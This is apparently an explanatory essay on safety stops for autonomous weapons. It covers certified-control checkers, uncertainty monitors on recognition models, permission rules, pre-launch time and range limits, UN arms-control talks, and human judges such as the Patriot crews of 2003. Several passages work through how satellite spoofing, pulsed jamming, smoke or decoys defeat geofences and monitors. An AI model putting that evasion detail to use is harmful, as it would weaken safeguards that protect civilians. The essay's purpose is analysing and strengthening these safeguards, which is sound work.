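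The same choice arises for a weapon's civilian trigger. A trigger that aborts whenever it detects something warm is simple and detects most people, but it would also stop the attack for a dog or a recently parked car. To distinguish these from people, it needs the kind of network the designer was trying to avoid relying on. This argument rests on examples rather than a proof, and Jackson and colleagues accept that a monitor lacking one of the three properties can still be useful. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, may act too late to prevent a collision but still reduce its severity.

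One solution relies on checking an answer often being much easier than finding it, as with a completed sudoku. The main system does all the perception, then submits a certificate containing the action it proposes, a selection of sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which ones to submit but can't alter or invent them. A small checker tests the certificate against fixed rules and blocks the action if it fails.

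The main system submits lidar points to show that the road ahead is clear. Each point is physical evidence that nothing stood between the sensor and the surface that reflected the pulse. The checker confirms that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points extend to the edges of the lane, and that no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set limit. An obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have blocked at least one of those pulses, so no such obstacle can be within the stopping distance.

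The main system may leave out points it classifies as snow. If it leaves out a real obstacle by mistake, the missing points leave a gap and the checker rejects the certificate. An error in the main system therefore causes an unnecessary stop instead of a collision, at least for obstacles above the minimum size. Jackson and colleagues admit that this is less attractive where stopping is dangerous. In that respect the design suits weapons better than cars, since breaking off an attack is usually safer than braking hard on a motorway.

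### What the experiments found

Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale car with a lidar and a camera. They dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow. With suitable filter settings, the checker accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. They then altered the main software so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The checker found the gaps and rejected the certificate.

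The checker had 32 lines of code, while the main software, including its libraries, had 2,162. The researchers proved by hand that the 32 lines matched their specification, and used an automated solver to confirm the geometric argument about gaps for up to 100 points. This is strong evidence that the checker is verifiable. The evidence that it is tolerant and sensitive is much weaker, because a few trials with props don't give an error rate.

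Lane markings were harder to check. For these, the certificate contained a camera image and two curves that the main system had identified as the edges of the lane. The checker tested whether the curves were parallel, the right distance apart, and matched to bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the checker caught several wrong lane lines, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. But the check also failed when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. It took 0.18 seconds on average, which the researchers considered too slow for a real car.

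A third experiment imitated an incident in which a Tesla apparently mistook a bright reflection along a concrete barrier for a lane line. The researchers stuck one strip of tape to the floor and another to a raised platform, so that the camera saw what looked like a normal lane. When they added lidar points to the certificate, the checker rejected it because one of the lines was not on the ground. However, the checker had to use the main system's estimate of where the ground was, because the software that calculates this was too complex to verify easily. The check therefore still depended on part of the shared perception working correctly.

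The researchers also wrote four hostile versions of the main software. One submitted false lane lines, one altered images, one submitted old images and one sent nothing. The checker detected all four. It accepted only images less than 0.8 seconds old and stopped the car if no certificate arrived within 0.8 seconds. A similar timeout would help if a weapon's main computer froze in flight, provided that the checker ran on its own hardware and could disarm the warhead.

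### What a weapon could certify

Nobody appears to have built a checker of this kind for a weapon, but the car experiments suggest which claims would suit one.

| Claim | Evidence that a small checker could test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit has not passed | A signed clock reading | The clock runs slow |
| The weapon is inside its permitted area | A signed satellite position and a stored boundary | A false satellite signal, or wrong coordinates in the boundary |
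| Nobody is standing on open ground near the target | Closely spaced lidar points that all lie on the ground | The ground model, or somebody who arrives after the scan |
| The target is hot and the size of a vehicle | Thermal pixels and a lidar outline | It may be a tractor |
| The target is a tank | None without a recognition model | The model's label |
| A person near the target is a combatant | None without a judgment about conduct and role | Almost everything |

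A signed position shows that the main computer didn't alter the satellite receiver's output, but not that the position is correct. If an opponent feeds the receiver a false signal, the receiver will sign the false position.

The claim about open ground is the most interesting because it covers the person behind the parked van. A certificate would have to show lidar points on all the ground within range of the fragments. Because the van leaves a gap in the points, the certificate fails and the weapon aborts without detecting anybody.

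The amount of data seems manageable. A circle with a radius of 20 metres covers 1,257 square metres, and placing a point every 30 centimetres in both directions gives about 14,000 points. In a timing test by Jackson and colleagues, signing and verifying 100 points with a shared secret took 1.4 milliseconds. If the time grows in proportion to the number of points, 14,000 points would take about 0.2 seconds, during which a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres.

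The main drawback of this trigger is false aborts. Trees, roofs, parked cars and the target itself hide ground, so the trigger would stop nearly every attack in a town. In open country, it would treat a bush as a person. Someone lying flat raises the surface by only 20 or 30 centimetres, so the checker would also need an accurate model of the ground. It would work best in a bare desert, where civilians are least likely to be present.

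The target's class is harder to check. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their lidar certificate covers only shape and size, so the checker could fail to distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock. They don't see this as a weakness of certificates in general. They argue that if a designer can explain what evidence justifies a judgment, a checker can probably test that evidence, and that if the designer can't, we should doubt the judgment.

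This puts pressure on sellers of weapons that supposedly recognise tanks, but it may be too demanding. The same paper notes that engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down a short rule that links pixels to objects. People can't state such a rule either, yet they recognise tanks well.

A person's status is even harder to certify. Jackson and colleagues trust their lane certificate less than their lidar certificate because lane markings are a social convention whose meaning doesn't follow from physical properties. Whether somebody is a civilian depends on their role and what they are doing, which lidar points can't establish. A certificate could at most support the claim that no people of any kind are present.

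### Stops based on the model's own doubt

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) conclude that when no simple check of the raw data will work, the monitor has to watch the recognition model, through either its inputs and outputs or its internal activity. In their example of an emergency braking system, a laser can detect an object but can't tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a camera's raw pixel values mean little by themselves. An abort trigger based on such a monitor stops the attack when the model shows signs of being unreliable.

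The simplest sign is a low confidence score. A classifier's last step usually rescales its internal values into scores that add up to one, and the trigger aborts if the top score is below a threshold. But rescaling doesn't turn the values into meaningful probabilities, and the scores are often too high. They also have to add up to one when the object belongs to none of the classes, so a classifier whose only classes are tank, lorry and tractor would still divide the full score among them when shown a combine harvester.

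Disagreement within an ensemble of networks is a different sign. Engineers train several networks to run on the same image, and the weapon aborts if they disagree. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which it runs many times with random parts switched off to measure how much the answers vary. Both methods need several passes through a network for each image, which burdens a small onboard computer. They also miss any error that all the versions share.

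Other monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs. One kind uses a second network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data. Another kind compares the activity inside the classifier with patterns engineers recorded during training. Either could flag the tractor with the long boom.

An abort trigger that detects unusual images doesn't directly detect wrong labels. It may cause a false abort when the model correctly labels a tank under a new type of camouflage net. It may also miss an error when the model mislabels an ordinary tractor at dusk, because the image looks familiar. According to Ferreira and colleagues, most detectors of unusual inputs produce many false positives and false negatives when researchers test how well they identify the model's errors. An earlier comparison by Ferreira found poor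 results for several methods that had performed well in their original papers.

Monitors do better on narrower tasks. The survey describes how Cofer and colleagues combined four monitors for an aircraft taxiing under the control of a neural network. On their test data, the monitors kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have steered it off. But keeping to a runway is largely a geometric task. According to the survey, checks against other sensors work mainly for such tasks, and simple sensor signals can't adequately monitor a purely semantic task such as classification.

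A monitor can also learn when a model tends to fail. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained one on conditions such as weather, type of scene, time of day and image contrast. It produces readable rules, for example that the model is reliable on a city street on a clear day. On the driving data they used, it improved safety more than other current monitors did while keeping the car available. A commander could read such rules before launch, which is an advantage over a confidence score. But the monitor checks the conditions, so it would probably accept the classifier's wrong label for a tractor in bright sunshine.

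Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, recommend combining several "guards" around a learned sensor. One guard checks the environment, for example with a photocell that detects poor light. Another checks the state of the model, and a third checks whether its outputs are within normal limits. They advise keeping machine learning out of the guards, because it could make the guards impossible to verify. They also think that a confidence value the model computes as part of its prediction is unlikely to be diverse enough by itself.

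### Confident errors and unseen people

Abort triggers based on model uncertainty work only if the error produces a detectable sign in the model. Suppose the tractor's boom resembles a gun barrel so closely that the classifier gives "tank" a score of 0.99. The score is high because the network's internal activity resembles what a real tank produces, so a monitor that examines this activity may find nothing unusual. Models in an ensemble may also agree on "tank" if they were trained on similar images.

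Bloomfield and colleagues discuss a guard that makes small changes to the most important features of an image and counts how often the label stays the same. A stable label normally suggests a reliable prediction. But they warn that the test doesn't work for unfamiliar inputs, because similar strange images could all receive the same label. For example, the classifier might label every slightly altered picture of the tractor as a tank.

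So these stops probably catch errors caused by fog, blur or poor light more often than confident mistakes about what an object is. If most of a policy's wrong attacks come from confident mistakes, the conditional miss rate could stay high even though the monitor raises many alarms in bad weather.

When a detector misses a person, there may be no confidence score to compare with a threshold, because the detector scores only the objects it reports. *TRIM* (2026) makes this point about missed objects in general and instead monitors activity inside a lidar detector over time. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a monitor trained directly on examples of whether a detector missed a person. The monitor also uses a foundation model, a large, broadly trained network, because earlier monitors relied only on signals from inside the detector.

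Both approaches could help when the detector overlooks a person who is visible in the data, but neither can help with the person behind the van. In that case, the only useful evidence is that part of the street is out of view, which a confidence score doesn't measure.

### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

Evidence also changes during a flight. Smoke may hide the target and then clear for a moment, or a jammed satellite receiver may briefly recover. If the abort trigger responds only to the latest reading, one good reading can restore permission to attack.

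Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a rule for changing a weapon's "permission state" in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He uses the term for the set of actions that the weapon's software may carry out without new human input. Under his rule, permissions should shrink immediately when the evidence gets worse, and should return only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given new input. The required combination of these conditions would depend on the weapon and the mission.

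Engineers call this kind of asymmetry hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses it to avoid switching back and forth around 20. Without it, a weapon's permission to attack could switch on and off as the evidence hovers around a threshold, and the attack could go ahead during one of the brief "on" periods.

One good reading isn't enough, because interference can produce one by accident. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, and interference gives each frame a 5% chance of passing the evidence test by accident. Over ten seconds, the chance that at least one of the 100 frames passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the rule requires ten passes in a row and the frames are independent, the chance that any particular run of ten passes is 0.05¹⁰, about 1 in 10 trillion.

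Real frames aren't independent. A gap in the smoke may last several seconds, and an opponent can switch a jammer off for exactly as long as the rule requires. This is why Oktenli includes confirmation from an independent source as well as duration.

His process has four parts:

1. Before the weapon enters service, its designers specify what evidence each action requires, from navigating to attacking, so that lawyers and commanders can review it.
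2. They write separate rules for losing a permission and for regaining it.
3. The software ties each recovered permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track or the navigation solution changes before the strike, the permission lapses.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself, for example with pulsed jamming, and record which permissions the weapon has at each moment.

The third part resembles the time limit in *Certified Control*, where the checker rejects any image more than 0.8 seconds old. The proposal would also add to Directive 3000.09, since Oktenli observes that current policy doesn't make the permission state over time a standard test measurement.

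He offers no experiment, so we don't know how many wrong attacks such a rule would stop or how many permitted ones it would prevent. The rule also works only if bad evidence looks bad. If the classifier labels the tractor a tank in every frame for 30 seconds, the evidence never appears to get worse, so the weapon keeps its permission. A good decoy could have the same effect.

The obvious military objection is that an opponent who knows the rule will jam continuously to create a sanctuary where the weapon can't attack. Oktenli replies that opponents already jam sensors and navigation, and that a weapon that kept its full permissions under jamming would still be jammed and would attack on worse evidence. He would define in advance what a weapon may still do when its evidence is poor. It might lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, track the target, relay data or return to a set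 area. It could still be allowed to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but would need fresh confirmation from outside for others.

This reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If an attack needs outside confirmation, a defender can protect the target by continuously jamming the radio link. But continuous jamming is easier to locate than intermittent interference, as Oktenli notes, and another weapon may be able to strike the jammer. A larger weapon with a radar, a thermal imager and a camera could also keep some of its permissions in the meantime. A small drone that carries only cameras has no independent sensor to confirm what they show, so under this rule a defender could protect a target from it with smoke.

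## The case for limits set before launch

A small drone that carries only cameras can't independently confirm what it recognises, and a check based on the model's uncertainty estimates will probably miss errors to which the model assigns high confidence. Another group of lawyers, diplomats and engineers therefore assumes that the weapon will sometimes misidentify things and that no trigger on board will reliably catch the error. They want people to choose, before launch, a time, a place and a type of target for which such an error would do little harm. Devices that don't have to recognise anything, such as a clock or a limited fuel load, would then enforce those limits.

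The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, is the best-known advocate of such limits. In May 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict, and on those that target people. For all others it recommended limits on the type of target (such as only objects that are military by nature), on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situation (such as only where no civilians are present). It also said people should supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time. The ICRC was still warning about "unconstrained" development and use in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

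The ICRC's reasons are mainly legal and ethical. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike, because it reacts to anything that matches a general "target profile". This is also a perception problem, since a profile that matches tanks may match some tractors too.

### Making a recognition error harmless

Suppose a classifier mislabels 1 in 100 tractors as a tank. If the weapon flies over 50 tractors and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one mislabelled tractor is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If it flies over land with no tractors, the probability is zero however often the classifier mislabels them, so the choice of place protects the farmer without relying on the classifier.

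The choice of target type can also help. Israel's Harpy, for example, is a drone that circles over an area and dives at radar transmitters. A receiver can detect a radar's signal and measure the frequency and timing of its pulses, which is much simpler than interpreting a picture. Airports and weather services also run radars, though, so the commander still has to know which transmitters are nearby.

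A limit on target type is the hardest to enforce because someone or something has to recognise the target. Limits on time and place are therefore very important. If the commander chooses them well, the weapon will have nothing within reach that it could harmfully mistake for its target.

### Clocks, fuel and flight range

Rules of this kind are older than computers. The 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the crew's control. It also banned torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target.

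A modern timer is more likely to fail because of how the designer connects it than because it is inaccurate. In 20 minutes, a quartz clock with an error of 50 parts per million drifts by 0.06 seconds, in which time a drone flying at 30 metres per second moves less than 2 metres. But if the flight computer has to start the timer, or if the timer can only send the computer a request to stop, the time limit fails when the computer freezes. A pin that pulls out at launch can start the timer instead, and the timer can control the firing circuit directly. If the circuit stays armed only while it receives a steady signal from the timer, the warhead also becomes safe if the timer breaks.

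The 1996 revised protocol on mines to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limits how often two safety mechanisms may both fail. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, at most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, for example because its battery runs flat. With both mechanisms, no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If the two failed independently, a backup with a failure rate of 1% would be enough, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. But the limit applies to the combined failure rate, so a manufacturer can't meet it by multiplying the two rates and ignoring faults that both mechanisms share.

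Fuel or battery capacity sets a limit on flight time that no software error can extend, but the limit is usually loose. A drone with a 40-minute battery on a 10-minute mission can stray for another half hour. A smaller battery would shorten that time but leave less reserve for a headwind. When the battery runs out, the drone comes down wherever it is, and its warhead is safe only if the fuze has also lost power.

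A time limit also caps the distance:

distance from launch ≤ (airspeed + tailwind) × time

In still air, a drone flying at 30 metres per second can travel 36 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it can reach an area of about 4,070 square kilometres. In three minutes it can travel 5.4 kilometres and reach 92 square kilometres. Because the area grows with the square of the time, short time limits are far more protective than long ones.

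Artillery shells have a firmer limit, because the gun's aim and the propellant charge largely determine where they land. The SMArt 155 shell releases its submunitions over a chosen spot, and each can search only the ground below it as it descends. A false navigation signal cannot divert the shell to another town, although a mistake by the gunners could send it there. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons of this kind only if every submunition has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature, among other conditions.

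### When the weapon is wrong about its position

A geofence can follow the shape of a valley or exclude a village, which a time or fuel limit cannot do. But it needs an estimate of the weapon's position, usually the same estimate that steers the weapon, and an opponent can interfere with that estimate.

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals arrive faint enough for a small transmitter to drown them out. Such jamming is at least easy to notice, because the receiver indicates that it has no position. The designer can make the weapon abort when that happens, but this causes false aborts wherever the opponent has a jammer.

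Spoofing is more dangerous because the opponent's counterfeit signals make the receiver calculate a false position without any sign of trouble. In 2013, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas spoofed a large yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. Their signals made the yacht appear to be drifting off course, so the crew corrected its heading, and each correction took it further from its real route. The electronic chart showed a straight line even though the yacht's wake curved. A geofence on the yacht would have used the same false position.

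Armed forces use encrypted satellite signals that are much harder to forge, but an opponent can still record real ones and rebroadcast them with a delay. An inertial unit would expose a sudden jump in position, but a slow shift is harder to detect because the inertial estimate also drifts. The inertial unit in the earlier example could be wrong by 450 metres after five minutes, so a false position that moves away at the same gradually increasing rate stays within the error the designer has to tolerate.

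A range limit restricts the damage spoofing can cause. Suppose the permitted area is a circle of radius 1 kilometre, centred 11 kilometres east of the launch point, and a town lies 16 kilometres east. An opponent's signal makes the drone appear 5 kilometres west of its true position. When the drone appears to have reached the centre of the permitted area, it is actually over the town, and the geofence allows the attack. A separate timer that disarms the warhead once the drone has had time to fly 12 kilometres would keep the town out of reach, however large the position error.

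The protection is much weaker to the sides. A circle with a 12-kilometre radius covers 452 square kilometres, 144 times the permitted area, and a different false signal could send the drone to a village 10 kilometres north. The designer can shrink this area with other devices that need no outside signal. A gyroscope that disarms the warhead if the drone leaves a 12-degree sector would reduce it to about 15 square kilometres. If the timer also kept the warhead unarmed for the first 10 kilometres, the area would fall below 5 square kilometres, provided the drone flew straight and at a steady speed.

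Wind makes the limit less exact. The timer has to expire after 343 seconds to keep the drone within 12 kilometres in a tailwind of up to 5 metres per second. In still air the drone would cover only 10.3 kilometres in that time and would barely enter the permitted area. In a headwind of the same strength it would cover 8.6 kilometres and would not reach the area. The crew can reduce this loss of range by measuring the wind and setting the timer just before launch, but a strict limit will still prevent some permitted attacks.

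### Brimstone's search area

The Brimstone missile combines several of these limits. Aircrew could give the original version, which had only a radar seeker, an area to search instead of a particular vehicle. It flies towards the area without looking for targets on the way, so it can pass over friendly troops. Once there, it compares radar echoes with stored signatures of armoured vehicles and attacks a match. If it finds none within the area, it destroys itself.

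The rocket motor limits the range to about 20 kilometres for the early version when launched from a fast jet. The missile flies faster than sound, so the time limit is also very short. At 400 metres per second, it would cross a search area 4 kilometres long in 10 seconds, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second would move only 150 metres in that time.

The boundary of the search area depends on navigation, but the original Brimstone used inertial sensors, so an opponent had no satellite signal to spoof. The flight is also too short for a large error to build up. With the same acceleration error as before, 0.01 metres per second squared, a 50-second flight would put the missile 12.5 metres off. Any error in the position it received from the aircraft would still carry over.

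The self-destruct rule is only partly independent of the missile's perception. The missile destroys itself if it reaches the end of its area without finding a target. The first condition depends on position, but the second depends on how the missile classifies objects, which it does with the same radar and stored signatures that guide its attack. If it misclassifies a bus as an armoured vehicle, it attacks the bus, and the self-destruct condition is never met.

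Brimstone's limits control where a recognition error can happen, but can't correct one. The crew has to judge before launch that the area contains no civilian objects that the missile's radar could mistake for armour.

### People who arrive after launch

The main objection to this view is that civilians can enter the permitted area after launch, and neither a timer nor a range limit responds to them. The weapon in the earlier example gets 100 of its 10,000 attacks wrong. If 30 of those would happen after the deadline or beyond the range limit, a perfect timer and range limit would stop those 30 and let the other 70 through. The conditional miss rate would be 70%, even though these devices share nothing with the camera. A civilian detector that used the policy's own camera might have a lower miss rate.

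An attack in Ukraine shows that an area limit can leave open who may be attacked inside it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that struck a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets, and said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If a weapon works like that, anyone inside the boundary is in effect a target, including a farmer crossing the field, a medic or a soldier trying to surrender.

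Supporters of limits reply that a short attack in an empty place leaves little time for anyone to arrive. The risk depends on traffic and on how long ago someone last checked the area. If vehicles arrive at random, with an average gap of m minutes, the probability that at least one arrives within T minutes is 1 − e^(−T/m).

| Time since the last check | Road with a vehicle every 10 minutes | Track with one vehicle a day |
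|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 0.3% |
| 20 minutes | 86% | 1.4% |
| 2 hours | Almost 100% | 8% |

The limit gives most of the protection a civilian detector would if an attack on the desert track is over within five minutes. On the busier road, it does so only if the attack is over in seconds. The time must be counted from the last check rather than from the launch, so a commander who relies on a two-hour-old satellite image is already in the bottom row. Real traffic is also less regular than the formula assumes, because refugees travel in convoys and farmers all go out at harvest.

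This reply rules out many missions, including nearly all attacks in towns, and attacks on roads that civilians use, unless the weapon arrives within seconds of the last check. It also rules out weapons that circle for hours waiting for a mobile missile launcher to come out of hiding, and long flights to places that nobody has watched recently. The Royal Air Force had the same problem with Brimstone in Afghanistan, where fighters and civilians were often close together. Its rules of engagement required a person to pick out each target, so the radar-only missile was of little use there, and the air force had a laser seeker added.

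The remaining targets include incoming missiles, warships in waters without other traffic, isolated radars, and armour in a strip of front line that civilians have left. The limits exclude the missions for which autonomy is most useful, such as those deep behind a front where jamming cuts the radio link. A commander may object to losing these missions, but their military value doesn't make an error in a crowded street any less likely. The harder problem for supporters is that even a front line without civilians contains people whom the law protects, such as the wounded. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would help, though a weapon that attacks only vehicles can still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

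Limits also depend on the people who set them. According to investigators, the operators in the Zaporizhzhia strike had chosen a gas station in a city as the drone's destination. Even a flawless timer and an unspoofable geofence would have allowed that attack.

### What the United Nations talks have produced

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the CCW. Their Group of Governmental Experts worked from a draft that it revised at each stage, and the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), adopts much of the case for limits. It would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. It also lists measures that states "should" take:

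- They should restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks that the weapon can carry out by itself.
- They should ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission.
- They should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
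- They should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft does not require any of these stops to be independent of the system that steers the weapon. A manufacturer could satisfy the wording with a self-destruct routine that runs on the flight computer and a perimeter that relies on the spoofable position estimate. The CCW's own rule on scattered mines is much stricter, since it requires a backup and sets a numerical limit on how often both mechanisms may fail.

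The group changed the draft before adopting a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, says the agreed elements include a requirement for control and human judgment and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Neither specified whether the clauses on perimeters and self-destruction were among those removed, so the December wording is not a reliable guide to what states accepted. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judges that the report understates the group's progress but is a sufficient basis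 for negotiations.

A clause on mission parameters seems to have remained in the adopted text. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said shortly before the adoption that it understood paragraph 36D to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. On that reading, people could set the limits before launch and leave the weapon to operate within them.

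At the same session the chair explained that a weapon counts as autonomous under the definition if people give it a class of targets and it chooses among them. The chair distinguished this from attacking a particular formation that personnel have identified themselves. A Brimstone sent to find armour somewhere in an area would therefore appear to fall under the definition, while one fired at a column the crew had already picked out might not. The definition also depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for.

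The next step was the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes it in detail; the publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. the draft contained neither, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status they left open.

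CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to keep human control. So no CCW rule currently requires a state to put a timer or a perimeter on an autonomous weapon, let alone an independent timer or perimeter.

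### The American directive and its revision

US Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires a weapon that can't keep to its limits on time and area to end the attack or get input from an operator. A drone without a radio link can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

The Department of Defense directive also requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected against adaptive opponents who take realistic countermeasures. Satellite spoofing is surely one of these, so a limit enforced by a geofence that any spoofer could move would be hard to defend in a review. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its set of targets or operating environment is substantially different. This matters for limits set before launch because a weapon modified to operate in towns instead of the desert no longer has the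 empty surroundings that made its recognition errors tolerable.

The directive may soon change, since the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. As of early December 2026, there is no clear public sign that the Pentagon has issued the new version. The update may be late or finished but unpublished, so nobody outside the department can tell whether the clause on time and area will survive.

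Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine, raised this risk in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) noted that the existing directive ensures that autonomous weapons "are geographically delimited in use, allow for termination", and withstand manipulation by opponents. He warned that a hasty revision could weaken these safeguards and lead to the deaths of American troops, allied soldiers or civilians in host countries. He requested answers by 26 June to six questions, including how the department would balance speed against the danger of manipulation and who was responsible for limiting civilian harm.

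Gallego also fears that an opponent could cause such an accident on purpose, so that the host country restricts American bases or flights. Spoofing would be one way to do it, at least against a weapon whose only boundary is a geofence.

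## The case for a human judge

A person watching the target can notice a farmer who drives into the permitted area after launch, which a timer or a range limit cannot do. Many soldiers and lawmakers would therefore let a human decide whether to abort. They regard a person as the most independent judge of a semantic condition available to a commander. A person knows things that no sensor on the weapon records, such as whether it is market day, and can radio a patrol to ask who is in the street. People also recognise objects differently from a classifier. Anyone who grew up near a farm would probably recognise the tractor with the long boom.

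Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, uses his own mistake to argue for human judgment. In August 2009, he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

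Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from behaviour and context. Software only compares the scene with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is little to cause errors.

His story also shows how people can err together. The snipers and the machine-gunners were looking for the same enemy, and if they had heard about the intercepts, they expected to see movement. The three sources agreed, but they may have given him little more evidence than one would have. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

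*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that the last moment before a strike is a bad time to rely on people, because stress and time pressure make them overlook relevant information. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on the radar aircraft supporting the pilots had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the pilots didn't know.

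The professor would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". Senior people would approve the target and the conditions of the attack in advance, and a weapon would have to be shown in tests to identify such targets better than humans do. In 2019 the professor thought that learned vision systems were far from passing, and so wanted people to keep identifying moving targets for the time being. Recognition models have improved a lot since then, but the complaint about human judges doesn't depend on how good they are.

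### What makes a person independent

A person can be independent of the weapon's perception in three ways, and may have one without the others:

- Different raw data: the person has information that did not come through the weapon's sensors, such as a call from an observer on the ground.
- Different interpretation: the person recognises objects in a way that goes wrong in other scenes than the classifier does.
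- Freedom from suggestion: the person forms an opinion before learning what the machine has concluded.

An operator who watches the drone's own video, with a red box drawn by the software and labelled "tank, 94%", has the same data as the model. If somebody is standing behind a parked van, neither can see them, and if compression has smeared a tractor's wheels into something like tracks, both see tracks. The operator does interpret the picture differently from the model, but the red box suggests an answer before the operator has had time to form one.

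Hiding the box until the operator has answered would remove the suggestion. Different data is harder to get, because it requires a second aircraft, a person on the ground or at least a recent report from someone else.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, explains that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters.

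The operators had little information to check this classification against. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons, so the crew saw a missile symbol, not a picture of an aircraft. They had about a minute to decide. The battery was also working alone because its communications equipment had not arrived. The inquiry thought a better view of the wider operation would have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

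They did have one check that seemed separate, an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that its IFF unit had probably lost power, although it appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working normally.

The IFF fault caused a common-mode failure in which the human operators were the second channel. The Patriot's computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile, so the fault helped to produce the wrong classification. It also left the operators without the reply that would have exposed the error.

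The inquiry blamed more than the IFF fault. In Hansard (2004), Britain's parliamentary record, the government also lists the wide criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

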